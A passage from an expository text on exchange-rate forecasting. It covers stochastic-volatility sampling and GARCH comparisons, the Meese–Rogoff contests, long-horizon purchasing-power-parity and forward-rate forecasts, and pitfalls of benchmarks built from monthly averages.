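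3. Given that path, draw a new label for each month. The probability of each normal is proportional to its weight times its density at $\ln y_t^2 - g_t$.
4. Given the path, draw new values of $\mu_g$, $\phi_g$ and $\sigma_g$. This resembles a regression of each log variance on the previous one.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat thousands of times.

After the early rounds, which still depend on the starting values, each round produces one set of parameters and one volatility path that fit the data. The differences between rounds show how uncertain the estimates are. Fan and colleagues, who use the ten-normal mixture, discard the first 30,000 rounds and then keep every fifth round until they have 4,000.

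Drawing the whole path at once takes much less computing. The simplest sampler changes one month's volatility at a time, but neighbouring volatilities are so closely related that each can move only slightly. In the pound data, Kim and colleagues needed 387 rounds of that sampler to get as much information about $\sigma_g$ as one independent draw would give. Their best whole-path sampler, which also draws $\phi_g$ and $\sigma_g$ without first fixing the volatility path, needed 16.

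The mixture is an approximation, but the researcher can correct the error by giving more weight to draws that are more probable under the exact model. For the pound, the correction changed the estimate of $\phi_g$ only from 0.9778 to 0.9775. The software in CRAN's *Stochastic Volatility Models with or without Leverage* makes the correction within the sampler.

The method also requires prior distributions, which describe which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Kim and colleagues use a prior for $\phi_g$ with a mean of 0.86 that rules out values of one or more, since at one the log variance would have no average to return to. Nearly a thousand daily observations easily outweigh such a prior, but a forecaster with 130 months of data has more reason to check how much it affects the results.

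### Simulating the forecast

Each retained round contains values for the three parameters and the latest log variance. To forecast next month's change, the forecaster draws a volatility shock, calculates next month's log variance, and draws a price change from a normal distribution with the corresponding variance. To forecast the single-month change $h$ months ahead, the forecaster updates the log variance $h$ times before drawing the price change. To forecast the total change over those $h$ months, the forecaster draws a price change for each month and adds them up.

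With 4,000 rounds, this produces 4,000 possible outcomes, and the 200th smallest is the forecast's 5th percentile. To calculate the log score, the forecaster averages the 4,000 normal densities at the value that occurred. The point forecast should be zero, but the average of 4,000 draws with a standard deviation of 2% typically misses zero by about 0.03 percentage points. Fan and colleagues calculate their point forecasts from such averages. Setting the forecast to zero would remove this noise, but the effect on the RMSFE is negligible.

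If the parameters and the current log variance are known, there is an exact formula for the expected variance of the single-period change:

$$E_t[y_{t+h}^2] = \exp\!\left(\mu_g + \phi_g^h\,(g_t-\mu_g) + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\phi_g^{2h}}{1-\phi_g^2}\right) .$$

The first two terms give the path the log variance would follow back to its average without new shocks. The third term accounts for future shocks. These are as likely to lower the log variance as to raise it, but because the variance is the exponential of the log variance, an increase raises it by more than an equal decrease lowers it.

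Suppose the pound's monthly standard deviation is typically 2% but a crisis has raised it to 5%, and let $\phi_g = 0.95$ and $\sigma_g = 0.2$.

| Months ahead | Share of the gap in log variance that remains | Standard deviation without new volatility shocks | Square root of expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 95% | 4.78% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 86% | 4.39% | 4.51% |
| 6 | 74% | 3.92% | 4.11% |
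| 12 | 54% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| 24 | 29% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| 60 | 5% | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| Long run | 0% | 2.00% | 2.22% |

The variance of the change over a year is the sum of the twelve monthly variances, which gives a standard deviation of 14.3%. A forecaster who assumed the crisis would last all year would get 17.3%, and one who ignored the crisis and used the long-run average would get 7.7%.

### Why the distribution has fat tails

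Each simulated price change is drawn from a normal distribution, but the variance differs between draws, so the combined distribution is not normal. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The overall standard deviation is then 2.24%. Under a normal distribution with that standard deviation, changes of more than three standard deviations, or 6.7%, would occur 0.27% of the time. Under the combined distribution they occur 1.27% of the time, nearly five times as often, and almost all of them come from draws with the 3% standard deviation. Very small changes are also more common, with 26% falling within half a percentage point of zero, compared with 18% under the normal distribution.

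Statisticians measure the weight of the tails by kurtosis, which is 3 for any normal distribution. For RW-SV, the long-run value is

$$3\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_g^2}{1-\phi_g^2}\right) ,$$

or 4.5 with the parameters in the crisis example and 5.3 with the estimates for the daily pound. One month ahead, a forecaster who knew the current volatility would face a kurtosis of only 3.1, because volatility can't change much in a month. The tails get fatter as the horizon for the single-period change lengthens. In practice they are also fatter at one month, since the forecaster is unsure about the current volatility and the parameters.

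### What a wrong variance costs

If price changes are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of $s$, the average loss in log score per period is

$$\ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

Forecasting a spread of 2.5% a month when the true spread is 5% lowers the log score by an average of 0.81 points a month, while the reverse error lowers it by 0.32. Understating the spread is worse because the log score penalizes large misses heavily. At 0.81 points a month, a model would fall 3 points behind one with the correct spread in four months, which Fan and colleagues would count as strong evidence against it. A short crisis can therefore determine which model scores better over many years.

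Small errors matter much less. A standard deviation that is 10% too low reduces the log score by about 0.012 points a month, or 2.4 points over 200 months.

Each of the two large errors raises the average CRPS by 0.23 percentage points. The increases are equal because swapping $s$ and $\sigma$ does not change the formula for the loss.

Forecasts also get a better log score on average when they account for uncertainty about volatility. If standard deviations of 2.5% and 5% are equally likely, always forecasting 2.5% scores an average of 0.40 points a month worse than using the true standard deviation, and always forecasting 5% scores 0.16 worse. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 3.95%, which matches the average variance, scores 0.11 worse. A mixture of the 2.5% and 5% normals does better still, and RW-SV's simulations produce a mixture of this kind.

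### Constant variance, rolling windows and GARCH

The simplest alternative estimates one standard deviation from all past data. This is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in crises.

A rolling window adapts, but with a delay and sometimes abruptly. Suppose a forecaster estimates volatility from the last 24 monthly changes. Their standard deviation is 2% until a single 10% change occurs. The estimate then jumps to 2.8%, stays there for two years and falls back to 2% when the large change drops out of the window, even if nothing unusual happens in the market that month.

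GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, gives recent changes more weight and lets their influence fade. In the common GARCH(1,1) version, the variance is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,y_{t-1}^2 + \alpha_2\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0.2$, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.85$, the long-run standard deviation is 2%. If volatility is at that level and the price falls by 6%, next month's standard deviation rises to 2.7%. If the price doesn't move, next month's standard deviation falls to 1.9%.

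Given the parameters, past price changes fully determine the GARCH variance. This makes the likelihood easy to calculate, and estimation takes a fraction of a second, but it also means that volatility cannot rise without a large price change and that a large change always raises it. In RW-SV, a 6% fall could reflect higher volatility or an unlucky draw, and the volatility estimate allows for both. RW-SV also gives the next price change fatter tails than basic GARCH, under which it is normal when the parameters are known.

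Kim and colleagues compared how well these models fit the 946 daily changes in the pound. Higher log likelihoods are better.

| Model | Log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Constant variance, normal shocks | −1018.2 |
| Constant variance, fat-tailed shocks | −964.6 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | −928.1 |
| SV, normal shocks | −918.6 |
| GARCH, fat-tailed shocks | −917.2 |

Letting the variance change improves the fit by 90 to 100 points, and the choice between SV and GARCH matters much less. SV fitted better than GARCH with normal shocks for all four currencies. Fat-tailed GARCH, which has one more parameter, fitted slightly better than SV for three of them and much better for the yen. SV's advantage over GARCH with normal shocks may therefore come largely from its fatter tails. These results measure fit to past data, not forecast accuracy.

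The limited out-of-sample evidence also favours SV over basic GARCH. *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* (2019) reports that SV predicted changes in the euro–dollar rate better than GARCH(1,1). The paper describes this exercise as "somewhat anecdotal" and recommends tests on more data sets and against stronger competing models.

Other studies score the volatility forecast itself. True volatility can't be observed, so they compare the forecast with realized volatility, the sum of squared price changes over very short intervals. *What events matter for exchange rate volatility?* (2024), for example, uses one-minute changes in the Australian dollar. In *Bayesian modeling and forecasting of 24-hour high-frequency volatility* (2012), a study of the financial crisis, SV models explained 73% of the variation in daily volatility, compared with 47% to 57%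 for GARCH models that used the same five-minute data. That gap is large, but models of five-minute data differ greatly from a monthly RW-SV. In *Empirical Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Model by Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* (2013), Takaishi also found SV more accurate than GARCH for two Tokyo shares, although he measured past volatility and did not forecast it.

More elaborate versions of GARCH do not necessarily close the gap. *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain* (2026) tested a version in which volatility shocks fade very slowly. Over the last 30% of each sample, that version forecast volatility about as accurately as GARCH(1,1).

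Some comparisons also favor SV for reasons that have little to do with how volatility behaves. *Forecasting the Volatility of Energy Transition Metals* (2025) averages its SV forecasts over many possible parameter values but computes its GARCH forecasts as if the estimated values were certain. This makes the GARCH distributions too narrow, especially in short samples. A fairer test would allow for parameter uncertainty in both models.

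Changing volatility may matter less in monthly data than in daily data. Over Fan and colleagues' 200 monthly forecasts for the pound, RW-SV had a total log score of −272.1. A normal distribution with a constant standard deviation, set with hindsight to match the RMSFE, would have scored about −274.5. RW-SV's advantage is therefore about 0.012 points a month, compared with 0.105 points a day in the fit to daily data for the pound. A real forecaster would have had to choose the constant in advance, so RW-SV's advantage in practice is probably somewhat larger.

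RW-SV's distributions were also too wide in that test, so letting volatility change does not guarantee that a forecast has the right width. The outcome should have fallen in the lowest or highest tenth of the forecast distribution in about 40 of the 200 months, but did so in only 16.

### Fat-tailed and skewed shocks

Returns often have fatter tails than changing volatility alone can produce in the basic model. A common solution is to draw $z_t$ from a Student t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal. Iseringhausen estimates between 5.8 and 8.5 degrees of freedom for his four currencies. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails, and the normal corresponds to infinitely many. For the Australian dollar, his estimates imply a kurtosis of about 9 from changing volatility alone and about 17 with the fat-tailed shocks, compared with an actual figure of 21.

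Another extension accounts for leverage, the tendency of share prices to become more volatile after they fall. Omori and colleagues model it as a negative correlation between $z_t$ and the volatility shock that feeds into the next period. With this timing, the expected price change stays at zero and the distribution for the next period stays symmetric, but the total change over several periods becomes skewed because falls tend to come before larger moves.

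Currency returns can be skewed for other reasons. In the carry trade, investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and buy one with high rates, such as the Australian dollar. If they all try to close these trades at once, the Australian dollar falls sharply and the yen jumps. Iseringhausen therefore lets the skewness of the shocks vary over time according to its own random process. He shifts the shocks to keep their mean at zero, so that skewness doesn't create a drift. He found that skewness was mostly negative for the Australian dollar and mostly positive for the yen.

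He tested one-day-ahead risk forecasts on 2,722 days from 2007 to 2017. For the Australian dollar, each model forecast a limit that daily rises should exceed 0.5% of the time, or on about 14 days. Rises exceeded the symmetric fat-tailed model's limit only once, so that model greatly overstated the risk of large rises. They exceeded the limit four times when the model included constant skewness and seven times when it let skewness change, which is closer but still too few. Changing skewness also improved most forecasts of the average size of extreme moves for the Australian dollar and the yen, but worsened most of them for the Swiss franc, so the benefit seems to depend on the currency.

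Iseringhausen also found that lower skewness tended to precede higher returns on a currency, which may mean that investors demand compensation for the risk of a crash. If so, the expected change is not exactly zero. But his skewness estimates for each day use the whole sample, including later data, so this result doesn't show that a forecaster could have beaten the no-change forecast at the time.

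Richer models are harder to estimate. The shape of Iseringhausen's noise distribution depends on both its skewness and the fatness of its tails, so he had to prepare about 470,000 mixtures of ten normal distributions. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) applies a similar idea to output and inflation. *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that no mixture method exists for some models that link the volatilities of two currencies, and it compares three such models on the Australian and New Zealand dollars.

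## Contests on point forecasts of exchange rates

Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983) set up the contest that researchers have since repeated with new predictors, currencies and methods. It compared the no-change forecast with three economic models at horizons of one, six and twelve months, using monthly data from 1973 to 1981 on the dollar against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and on the trade-weighted dollar. All three models explained the exchange rate by relative money supplies, output and interest rates, and the fuller versions added expected inflation and trade balances.

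The models lost even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of these variables. To predict the pound in December 1980 from December 1979, for example, they estimated an equation on data up to December 1979 and then fed it the actual money supplies, output and interest rates of December 1980. The no-change forecast used only the price in December 1979. Twelve months ahead, the no-change forecast for the pound had an RMSFE of about 10%, compared with 14% to 15% for the three models.

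Poor forecasts of money or output can't explain this result, because the models were given the actual values. The equations must have been wrong, incomplete or unstable, at least in the form that Meese and Rogoff estimated. *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century* (Engel and Wu, 2023) points out that the contest measured how well the models fitted new data, and was not strictly a test of forecasts. A model could fit well and still be useless to a forecaster who doesn't know next year's interest rates.

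### Rossi's answer: "it depends"

Rossi repeated the contest for her 2013 survey, using newer data and the predictors that economists had proposed since. She concluded that whether exchange rates can be forecast depends on the predictor, horizon, sample, model and evaluation method.

The traditional predictors (interest rates, prices, money and output) mostly did badly. Rossi found more promise in Taylor rules and net foreign assets. A Taylor rule describes how a central bank sets its interest rate in response to inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. If two central banks follow such rules, a forecaster can predict the exchange rate from differences in their countries' inflation rates and output gaps, since these indicate where relative interest rates are heading. Net foreign assets are what a country's residents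 own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners. A country with large net debts eventually has to export more, and a weaker currency helps it do so.

In her own tests, only Taylor rules showed consistently significant forecasting ability at short horizons. Monetary models that pooled data from several countries had some success at long horizons. Models based on money or relative prices typically had none at horizons under two or three years. Linear models with few estimated coefficients did best.

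Small choices in preparing the data could also change the result. One version of the monetary model assumes the exchange rate returns to a level implied by money and output. When researchers estimated this long-run relation instead of fixing it in advance, the model's predictive power became much weaker or disappeared.

Significant results did not necessarily mean smaller errors. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Forecasting with Long Maturity Forward Rates*, Darvas and Schepp (2024) found that most of the error ratios in Rossi's survey were above one at both short and long horizons. Of the 111 ratios for forecasts four years ahead, only two were below one, each by 1%. Significant results are compatible with ratios above one if the tests adjust for estimation error, as Clark and West's does.

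Models that beat the random walk usually did so only for some countries and for short periods. *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux* (2019), by Cheung, Chinn, Pascual and Zhang, reached much the same conclusion with data from 1973 to 2014. The most promising of their eight models used the real exchange rate, which is the exchange rate adjusted for consumer prices in the two countries. But a model that worked well for one currency in one period, by one measure, did not reliably work for that currency in another period or by another measure.

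A forecaster can profit from occasional predictability only by knowing in advance when it will occur. Some of the apparent predictability is probably luck. If researchers tested 20 useless predictors on nine currencies at four horizons, they would run 720 tests, and about 36 would be significant at the 5% level.

### Forecasts over several years

The strongest claims to have beaten the no-change forecast concern total changes over two to five years. Many of them rest on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates tend to offset differences in price levels. Let $q_t$ be the log real exchange rate and $\bar q$ its past average. If half of any gap between them closes in $H$ months through movements in the exchange rate, the forecast total change over $h$ months is

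$$-\left(1 - 0.5^{\,h/H}\right)(q_t - \bar q) .$$

Suppose the pound is 20% above its average real value and the half-life of the gap is three years. The model then forecasts a fall of 0.4% over the next month, 4% over a year, 10% over three years and 14% over five. If monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 2%, the total change has a standard deviation of 2%, 7%, 12% and 15% at those horizons. The forecast fall is a fifth of the standard deviation at one month and almost equal to it at five years.

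Michele Ca' Zorzi and Michał Rubaszek call this forecasting "on a napkin" because it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The important step is choosing the half-life in advance instead of estimating it, which removes a source of error. In *Exchange Rate Forecasting on a Napkin* (2020), they used data from 1975 to 2017 on seven currencies, including the euro, yen and pound. Their forecasts beat the random walk at horizons of two to five years but not at shorter ones. In *Monetary Policy and the Predictability of Nominal Exchange Rates* (2021), Eichenbaum, Johannsen and Rebelo also used the real exchange rate and had similar success at horizons of three to six years.

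Darvas and Schepp claim to beat the random walk at every horizon from one month to five years. Their predictor is a long-maturity forward rate, which they calculate from today's exchange rate and the two countries' interest rates. If the pound costs 1.25 dollars and five-year interest rates are 4% in the United States and 3% in Britain, the five-year forward rate is $1.25 \times (1.04/1.03)^5$, or about 1.31 dollars.

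They do not use 1.31 dollars as the forecast. Under uncovered interest parity the pound would be expected to rise to that price, but their model predicts that it will fall when the forward rate is high by past standards. They derive this from the Engel–West price equation, in which a long-maturity forward rate can indicate how far a currency is from its fundamental value. Forecasting takes two simple regressions:

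1. Regress next month's change in the log exchange rate on the current log forward rate.
2. Regress next month's log forward rate on the current one.
3. Use both equations to forecast one month ahead, feed the results back in, and repeat until the chosen horizon.

Darvas and Schepp did this with three-, five- and ten-year forward rates and averaged the forecasts. They first estimated the model on data from 1979 to 1989, then tested it from January 1990 to January 2023, adding one month of data at a time. For comparison, they ran similar models that used either the real exchange rate or the current level of the exchange rate as the predictor. The table converts their results to RMSFE ratios against the driftless random walk. From 1999, the euro continues the mark's series.

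| Currency pair | Predictor | 1 month | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark–dollar | Long-maturity forward rate | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Mark–dollar | Real exchange rate | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Mark–dollar | Exchange-rate level | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pound–dollar | Long-maturity forward rate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Pound–dollar | Real exchange rate | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
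| Pound–dollar | Exchange-rate level | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pound–mark | Long-maturity forward rate | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Pound–mark | Real exchange rate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Pound–mark | Exchange-rate level | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

The one-month gains are tiny. The forward-rate model's ratio for the mark is 0.996, and its other two ratios are even closer to one. At five years, its error for the mark is 24% smaller than the random walk's, a large gain by the standards of this literature. The real exchange rate does better than the forward rate for the pound against the mark, but the test gives it a slight advantage because Darvas and Schepp assume that forecasters know each month's consumer prices before the statistics offices publish them.

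Darvas and Schepp first proposed the model in a 2007 working paper, with results up to 2006. Later data provide a fairer test because they could not have influenced the original design. In 2007–2010 the model's three-year forecasts of the mark failed badly, with an RMSFE ratio of 1.76 and the right direction in only 19% of cases. Darvas and Schepp suggest that the financial crisis, when investors rushed into safe assets and monetary policy was unusual, changed what long-term interest rates revealed about currencies. From 2011 to 2023 the ratio was 0.75 for the mark, 0.93 for the pound against the dollar and 1.01 for the pound against the mark.

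The result for the pound against the dollar also depends on when the data start. If they start in 1985 instead of 1979, the five-year ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.99, so the advantage almost disappears. The mark's ratio rises only from 0.76 to 0.80, so its result is more convincing.

Smaller errors did not reliably produce larger profits. For the mark, trading on the model's forecasts earned about 3% a year above the risk-free rate, before transaction costs, but at shorter horizons this was not significantly more than a simple carry trade earned. With a new decision every three years, the model and the carry trade led to the same choice in nine of eleven cases.

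### An intermediate peak in predictability

Predictability can stop growing as the horizon lengthens. *Reconciling Random Walks and Predictability* (Bakker, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, divides the exchange rate into a trend that follows a random walk and a temporary deviation that fades. If the pound rises by 20% and 18 points of that are temporary, the best forecast is an eventual fall of 18%, compared with 2% if only 2 points are temporary.

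Suppose the temporary part has a standard deviation of 10% and a half-life of two years, and independent shocks move the trend with a standard deviation of 5% a year. A forecaster who could observe the two parts separately would be able to explain the following shares of the variance of total changes:

| Horizon | Predictable share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% |
| 3 years | 20% |
| 5 years | 23% |
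| 10 years | 21% |
| 20 years | 14% |

The temporary part fades little over one year and almost completely over twenty, but by then the trend has moved so far that the correction matters less.

Bakker tested the idea with monthly surveys of what forecasters expected nine currencies to do against the dollar over the next twelve months. He multiplied the expected change by 1.5 for a two-year forecast, 2 for three years, 2.25 for four and 2.5 for five. If forecasters expected a 5% rise over one year, for example, his five-year forecast was a 12.5% rise.

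Over 2005–2024, the five-year survey forecasts beat the random walk for all nine currencies. The ratio of their RMSFE to the random walk's was 0.71 for the yen, 0.72 for the euro and 0.86 for the pound, but 0.97 for the Norwegian krone. The one-year forecasts did worse than the random walk for five of the nine currencies, including the yen, with a ratio of 1.13. At three years, the ratios for the Swiss franc, the New Zealand dollar and the krone were still above one.

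In these forecasts, every currency had its lowest ratio at five years, the longest horizon in the test, so the intermediate peak does not show. The peak appears only when Bakker fits regressions to the whole sample. For six of the nine currencies, the expected change explained the largest share of the variance at three or four years, and for the other three at five. Horizons of ten years or more would test the idea better, but two decades of data contain too few periods of that length.

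The multipliers also make it unclear how far the test is out of sample. Bakker set them in advance on the basis of his theory, but they almost exactly match the average coefficients in his whole-sample regressions, which are 2.2 at four years and 2.5 at five. This probably matters little, because the five-year forecasts beat the random walk for all nine currencies with any multiplier from 1 to 3. A larger concern is that 2005–2024 contains only four separate five-year periods, and all nine exchange rates are against the dollar, so one long swing in the dollar affects them all.

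### What a few five-year periods can establish

Engel and Wu show how easily a short sample can make a random walk look predictable. They used data on nine currencies against the dollar from January 1999 to March 2020 and tried to predict changes over one month, one year, three years and five years from the current level of the exchange rate alone. For the average of the nine, the level appeared to explain 76% of the variance of five-year changes.

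A random walk has no level to return to, but any finite stretch of one has an average. If the price is far above that average at one time, it must be below it at another, and in a regression these swings can look like a tendency to return. Overlapping observations make the problem worse. The five-year changes that start in January and February 2005 share 59 of their 60 months, so 21 years of monthly data contain only about four separate five-year changes, however many observations the regression appears to have.

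To test how strong the evidence was, they simulated 5,000 random walks of the same length as the data and with similar monthly changes. They ran the same forecasts on each and counted how often the results looked at least as good as the real ones. A regression as good as the one with 76% occurred in 6% to 9% of the simulations, depending on how they drew the shocks.

The out-of-sample results were weaker still. The five-year forecasts for the average currency had a Clark–West statistic of 2.96, above the usual 5% threshold of 1.645, but about half of the simulated random walks produced a value at least that high. Among the individual currencies, only the euro at one and five years gave results that would be unusual for a random walk.

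Engel and Wu then ran a similar check on thirteen other predictors, including the real exchange rate, interest-rate spreads and measures of financial risk. Three of the 52 combinations of predictor and horizon were significant at the 5% level, when two or three would be expected by chance. The real exchange rate at three years gave the strongest result, which only 1% of the simulations matched, but even this evidence weakened when they looked at each currency separately.

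Their simulations establish that ordinary significance tests find predictability far too often at long horizons. Their results do not show that the successful forecasts were flukes, because they did not reproduce the exact models in other papers, and with so few long periods, a test will often miss predictability that exists. They acknowledge that in many cases the data come close to rejecting the random walk.

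Darvas and Schepp avoid part of the problem because their equations predict one month at a time, so the regressions do not use overlapping changes, and their test covers 33 years. The five-year forecast errors still overlap, however, and 33 years contain fewer than seven separate five-year periods.

In their own simulations for the mark, only about 1% of samples without predictability gave results as good as the real ones at each horizon. These simulations assume that the exchange rate follows a random walk while the forward rate returns to an average. Since the forward rate is the exchange rate adjusted for the interest gap, the interest gap would have to offset every permanent movement in the exchange rate. Simulations without that assumption could produce less favourable results.

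Engel and Wu propose that an economic model should also have to forecast better than the exchange rate's own level does, since otherwise the economics adds nothing. The forward rate adds a great deal for the mark, where its five-year RMSFE ratio is 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the level. It adds almost nothing for the pound against the dollar, where its ratio is 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the level.

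Economic models have done better at explaining exchange rates than at forecasting them. In *Exchange Rate Models Are Better Than You Think* (2024), Engel and Wu report that a standard model now fits the dollar well, though it fit poorly from the 1970s to the 1990s. The model uses real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of global risk and the demand for liquid assets. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to better monetary policy, such as inflation targeting.

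This is evidence about fit, which is what Meese and Rogoff's contest examined. If the dollar rises whenever investors become nervous, a measure of nervousness will explain the rise well, but a forecaster would need to know today that investors will become nervous next month.

### What 8,413 published errors can show

Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange Rate Predictability: Fact or Fiction?*, collected 8,413 RMSFE ratios from about 50 studies published over forty years. The average ratio was 1.042, meaning that the models' errors were on average about 4% larger than the random walk's. The ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

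They then looked for features associated with better or worse forecasts. Other things being equal, models based on purchasing power parity had ratios about 7% lower than monetary models, and models based on real interest rates did about 8% worse than monetary models. Non-linear models had ratios about 5% higher than linear ones. Forecasts that pooled several countries had ratios about 3% lower. Each additional year of forecast horizon lowered the ratio by a little over 2%.

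These patterns are consistent with the claims made for long-horizon forecasts based on purchasing power parity. They do not support Rossi's favourable view of Taylor rules, which did no better than monetary models in this comparison. Ratios were no lower for recent forecast periods than for early ones, which suggests that forecasters have made little progress.

Jackson and Magkonis conclude that linear models based on purchasing power parity beat the random walk. However, their regression coefficient for purchasing power parity compares those models with monetary models, so it supports only the claim that they forecast better than monetary models. If a monetary model's forecast error were 1.10 times the random walk's, a 7% reduction would lower that ratio to 1.02, and the purchasing power parity model would still forecast worse than the random walk.

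Selective publication could distort the comparison. Suppose 100 researchers each test a useless predictor, and their ratios scatter around 1.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 25 will find a ratio below one by luck. If journals publish only those results, the average published ratio will be 0.98, and readers will see a 2% improvement that isn't real.

The published record is not that one-sided, since its average is above one. Papers often report many losing models beside the one they recommend, and many of the early papers made news because the models lost. Selection is more likely to affect particular groups of results, such as long-horizon forecasts, if researchers report those horizons mainly when they find predictability there.

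Jackson and Magkonis check for publication bias only in a limited way, by comparing journals. Ratios in the highest-ranked journals were about 3% lower, which they interpret as publication bias. But a comparison among published papers provides little evidence about results that researchers never published. Their comparison also excludes the lowest-ranked and unranked journals.

The count of 8,413 ratios also overstates the evidence, because one study can contribute hundreds of them and many studies use the same few currencies over the same decades. When Jackson and Magkonis allowed for similarities among ratios from the same study, they estimated the advantage of purchasing power parity at 6%, with a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

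### Monthly averages make a weak benchmark

Some forecasts appear to beat the random walk because the no-change forecast they are compared with was badly chosen. Suppose the pound costs 1.25 dollars for the first half of March and 1.27 from then until the end of April. The average is 1.26 for March and 1.27 for April. A no-change forecast of the April average will miss by a cent if it uses the March average, but will be exactly right if it uses the price on 31 March.

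The problem arises even if daily prices follow a perfect random walk. With $n$ trading days in a month, the change from one monthly average to the next is a weighted sum of $2n-1$ daily changes. The weights rise from $1/n$ to 1 at the start of the new month and then fall back. Two successive changes in the average have $n-1$ daily changes in common, which gives them a correlation of

$$\frac{n^2-1}{4n^2+2} .$$

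If the daily price follows a random walk and a month has 21 trading days, successive changes in the monthly average have a correlation of 0.249. Part of next month's change in the average is therefore predictable, even though daily changes are not.

*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, compares the last day's price with the last month's average as forecasts of future average exchange rates. For a simulated daily random walk, using the last day's price reduces the root mean squared forecast error for next month's average by 27% and predicts the direction in which the average will move 74% of the time. The paper makes the same comparison for 83 countries, with forecasts from January 2004 to September 2022. For ordinary exchange rates between two currencies, the median reduction in error was 24% at one month, 7% at three months and zero at a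 year.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a study's conclusion. The paper used simple models with daily or end-of-month prices to forecast the next month's average. These forecasts were significantly more accurate than the monthly-average benchmark in 74% to 80% of countries, but significantly more accurate than the price on the last day of the month in only 3% or 4%, about what chance would produce.

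A weak benchmark can also look strong when the models share its flaw. The models estimated on monthly averages did no better than the monthly-average no-change forecast, because neither reflected what had happened by the end of the month. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that the random walk was unbeatable without having tested it.

The right no-change forecast of a monthly average is the latest daily price, not the previous month's average. Most studies avoid this problem by forecasting end-of-month rates, as Darvas and Schepp do. Using the wrong benchmark also can't explain gains in accuracy at horizons of several years, since the difference between the two benchmarks almost disappears after twelve months.

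Effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against a trade-weighted basket of others, remained somewhat predictable under the stricter test. The best method significantly beat the end-of-month benchmark in 56% of countries for real effective rates, which also adjust for consumer prices, and in 37% for nominal effective rates. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* concludes that these indices do not behave like random walks. This is less surprising than it would be for a currency pair, because consumer prices move slowly and nobody trades a real effective exchange rate directly.

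### Right on average and wrong in most months

A no-change forecast can match the mean of the distribution but not its median or mode. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the mode is the most likely value.

Consider a high-interest currency that rises by 0.5% in 95% of months and falls by 9.5% in the other 5%. The expected change is exactly zero, because $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.05 \times 9.5$. Both the median and the mode are +0.5%. A rival that always forecasts +0.5% produces these results against the no-change forecast:

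| Measure | No change | Always +0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| RMSFE | 2.18% | 2.24% |
| Average absolute error | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Months with exactly the right change | 0% | 95% |

The rival forecast has larger squared errors than the no-change forecast, with an RMSFE ratio of 1.03, but almost halves the average absolute error. It also predicts the direction correctly in 95% of months, while the no-change forecast predicts no direction. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The mode is the best forecast if all that matters is hitting the outcome or coming very close.

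The example is extreme, but carry-trade currencies have the same kind of asymmetry. The share of correct directions, which some studies report, therefore measures something different from the RMSFE ratio. A model could predict the direction correctly in well over half of all months even if the expected change were always zero. Trading on its forecasts would not necessarily make money, since the rare losses could cancel all the gains.

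Short samples can make such a currency look more predictable than it is. There is a 13% chance that 40 months will pass without a fall. In that case, the rival forecast would beat the no-change forecast on every measure, including squared error, and a researcher would wrongly infer a steady upward drift.

RW-SV cannot describe this currency, because its symmetric shocks put the mean, median and mode of the log change all at zero.

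## Contests on density forecasts of exchange rates

A model can gain little over RW-SV on density scores merely by letting volatility change, since RW-SV does that too. Fan and colleagues compared economic models' forecasts of the pound with those of RW-SV and concluded that the models can beat it on both point and density forecasts.

### Coefficients that can switch off

Fan and colleagues argue that traditional models fail because their coefficients are fixed. An interest-rate gap might move the pound in some years and have no effect in others. But a model that lets every coefficient change every month is too flexible for a few hundred observations. Their Markov switching dynamic shrinkage process therefore allows each coefficient to be zero, stay constant at some other value, or change over time.

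With one predictor $x_t$, the model for the single-month change $h$ months ahead is

$$y_{t+h} = a_t + b_t x_t + \varepsilon_t , \qquad b_t = s_t\,\beta_t , \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \omega_t .$$

The shock $\varepsilon_t$ has the same kind of stochastic volatility as in RW-SV. The switch $s_t$ is zero or one, and each month it either stays the same or flips, with probabilities estimated from the data. The underlying coefficient $\beta_t$ keeps evolving while the switch is off. The variance of its steps, $\omega_t$, also changes over time, and occasional large negative shocks to the log of that variance shrink the steps almost to zero, so the coefficient stays nearly constant for a while. The intercept $a_t$ follows the same rules.

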